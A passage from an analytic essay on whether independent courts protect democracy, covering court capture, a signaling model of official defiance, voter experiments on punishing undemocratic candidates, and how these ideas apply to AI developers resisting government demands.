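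Independence from the government does not guarantee that judges will defend democracy either. O'Donohue (2026) argues in *How Courts Undermine Democracy* that a court may be fully independent of the government and still do damage if an outside group has captured it. Judges have undermined elections and legitimised military coups, according to Harvard's Center for European Studies. Staton and colleagues point to Chile in 1973 and Honduras in 2009, where clashes between the supreme court and the president gave coup plotters a legal excuse. O'Donohue blames selection rules that let one group choose the judges. Reforms that spread that power would guard against capture by any side, including the one now repairing Hungary's courts.

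Overall, the evidence makes it likely that independent courts help somewhat when other groups support them, but it does not show how much a court can do alone. The studies also measure the survival of democracy, a much larger event than the misuse of an algorithm. For example, the Dutch benefits office ruined thousands of families while the country's democracy was in no danger.

### What defiance can tell the public

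Staton, Reenock and Holsinger (2022) give a different account of how courts help, in a book that shares its title with the 2018 paper. A leader sometimes takes an extraordinary step, such as suspending a right, and says that an emergency requires it. The public cannot tell whether the emergency is real. A court that might strike the step down makes leaders more careful. It also lets the opposition respond less aggressively, because the court is checking the leader too. The drawback is that a leader facing a real emergency may sometimes do too little.

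In the paper's mathematical model, even disobedience can be useful, because the leader loses something by defying the court. Suppose a leader who is merely grabbing power would gain 3 points from the step, while a leader facing a real emergency would lose 8 by not taking it. If defying the court means losing 5 points, only a leader with a real emergency will do it, so the public can infer from defiance that the emergency is real. If the loss is only 2 points, both kinds of leader will defy the court and the public learns nothing. The judges must also be independent of the government and its opponents, and willing to issue rulings they expect the leader to ignore.

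This argument depends on officials facing serious penalties for defiance. No official has been penalized for the deportation flights of March 2025, so the public can infer little from the handover of the men about how urgent it was. The paper also predicts that attacks on judges endanger democracy more than occasional disobedience does. If so, purges like Turkey's are a worse sign than the roughly one in eight US lawsuits in which judges found that officials had broken an order.

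### Whether voters punish leaders who defy courts

The backlash theory depends on voters caring, which researchers can test with experiments. They invent pairs of candidates or policies, vary the details at random and ask people to choose, which shows how much each detail matters. The best-known American experiment of this type is Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik's *Democracy in America?* (2020). Some of their candidates held undemocratic positions, such as that a governor should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges appointed by the other party.

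Graham and Svolik found that candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12 percentage points of the vote on average, but much of that loss came from people who had little reason to prefer one candidate's party or policies. After accounting for party competition in real elections, they estimated that only about 3.5% of voters would punish a violation. If 3.5% of voters switched sides, a candidate heading for 52% of the vote would lose, but one heading for 55% would still win. The punishment therefore changes the result mainly in close races, and gerrymandering, the drawing of districts to favour one party, makes close races rarer.

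European voters also seem to care about their courts. In *Citizens’ Commitment to Judicial Independence*, Engst and Gschwend ran choice experiments in nine countries on reforms that would weaken the judiciary. Respondents in every country favoured independent courts, but the comparison suggests that polarisation and distrust of courts will strain this commitment. The experiments tested changes to the courts, not disobedience of a ruling, which voters may judge differently.

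Both experiments probably overstate the real penalty. Participants read a plain statement of what a politician wants to do, whereas real governments say that they are complying, that the order was unclear or that the judge had no authority, and ordinary voters cannot easily check these claims. The Trump administration, for example, still maintains that it obeyed Judge Boasberg. A president in a final term also has no election left to lose, although the president's party still faces elections.

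### What carries over to AI developers

The theories describe rulers and citizens. AI developers differ from the public in several ways, and these differences do not all have the same implications.

Because there are only a few leading AI developers, they can more easily learn what is happening to one another, and an attack on one becomes national news, as the many supporting briefs for Anthropic showed. But a government needs only one willing supplier. If four companies could do the same work and each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse would be about 6%. Each person who joins a public protest strengthens it, but a refusal by three out of four companies may change nothing except who gets the contract.

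State contracts also weaken a company's resistance, much as they weakened the law firms'. A developer that sells mostly to private customers risks less by suing, unless many of those customers are government contractors or the government can also delay its next model.

The Egyptian logic might protect AI developers somewhat, because they need enormous investment and investors may avoid a country where a minister can blacklist a company for speaking to the press. But investors can also move their money to a rival that accepts the government's terms. Sadat had to win over investors who could stay out of Egypt, whereas a large government that buys AI can choose among companies already competing for its business.

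Secrecy is the biggest obstacle to applying any of these theories. People cannot defend a ruling they have not heard of or vote against a government for defiance they cannot see. The statistics help little here, since experts who score a country's courts can rate only conduct they know about.

The studies also measure change in years, so they could not detect a harm that was complete before the first hearing. The periods of decline in Boese and colleagues' data lasted nearly five years on average, which gave judges, voters and foreign institutions time to react, though they often failed to. An agency can copy a database in an afternoon and start using a model on it within weeks, while Anthropic's expedited case in Washington took 200 days.

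AI may also remove one reason rulers keep courts. If a government can use AI to read its officials' messages and check every payment they approve, it no longer needs citizens' lawsuits to find out which officials are corrupt or disobedient. Nobody has yet tested whether governments with better means of monitoring their officials tolerate less from their judges. Researchers could start by comparing how countries treated their judges before and after putting procurement and tax records online.
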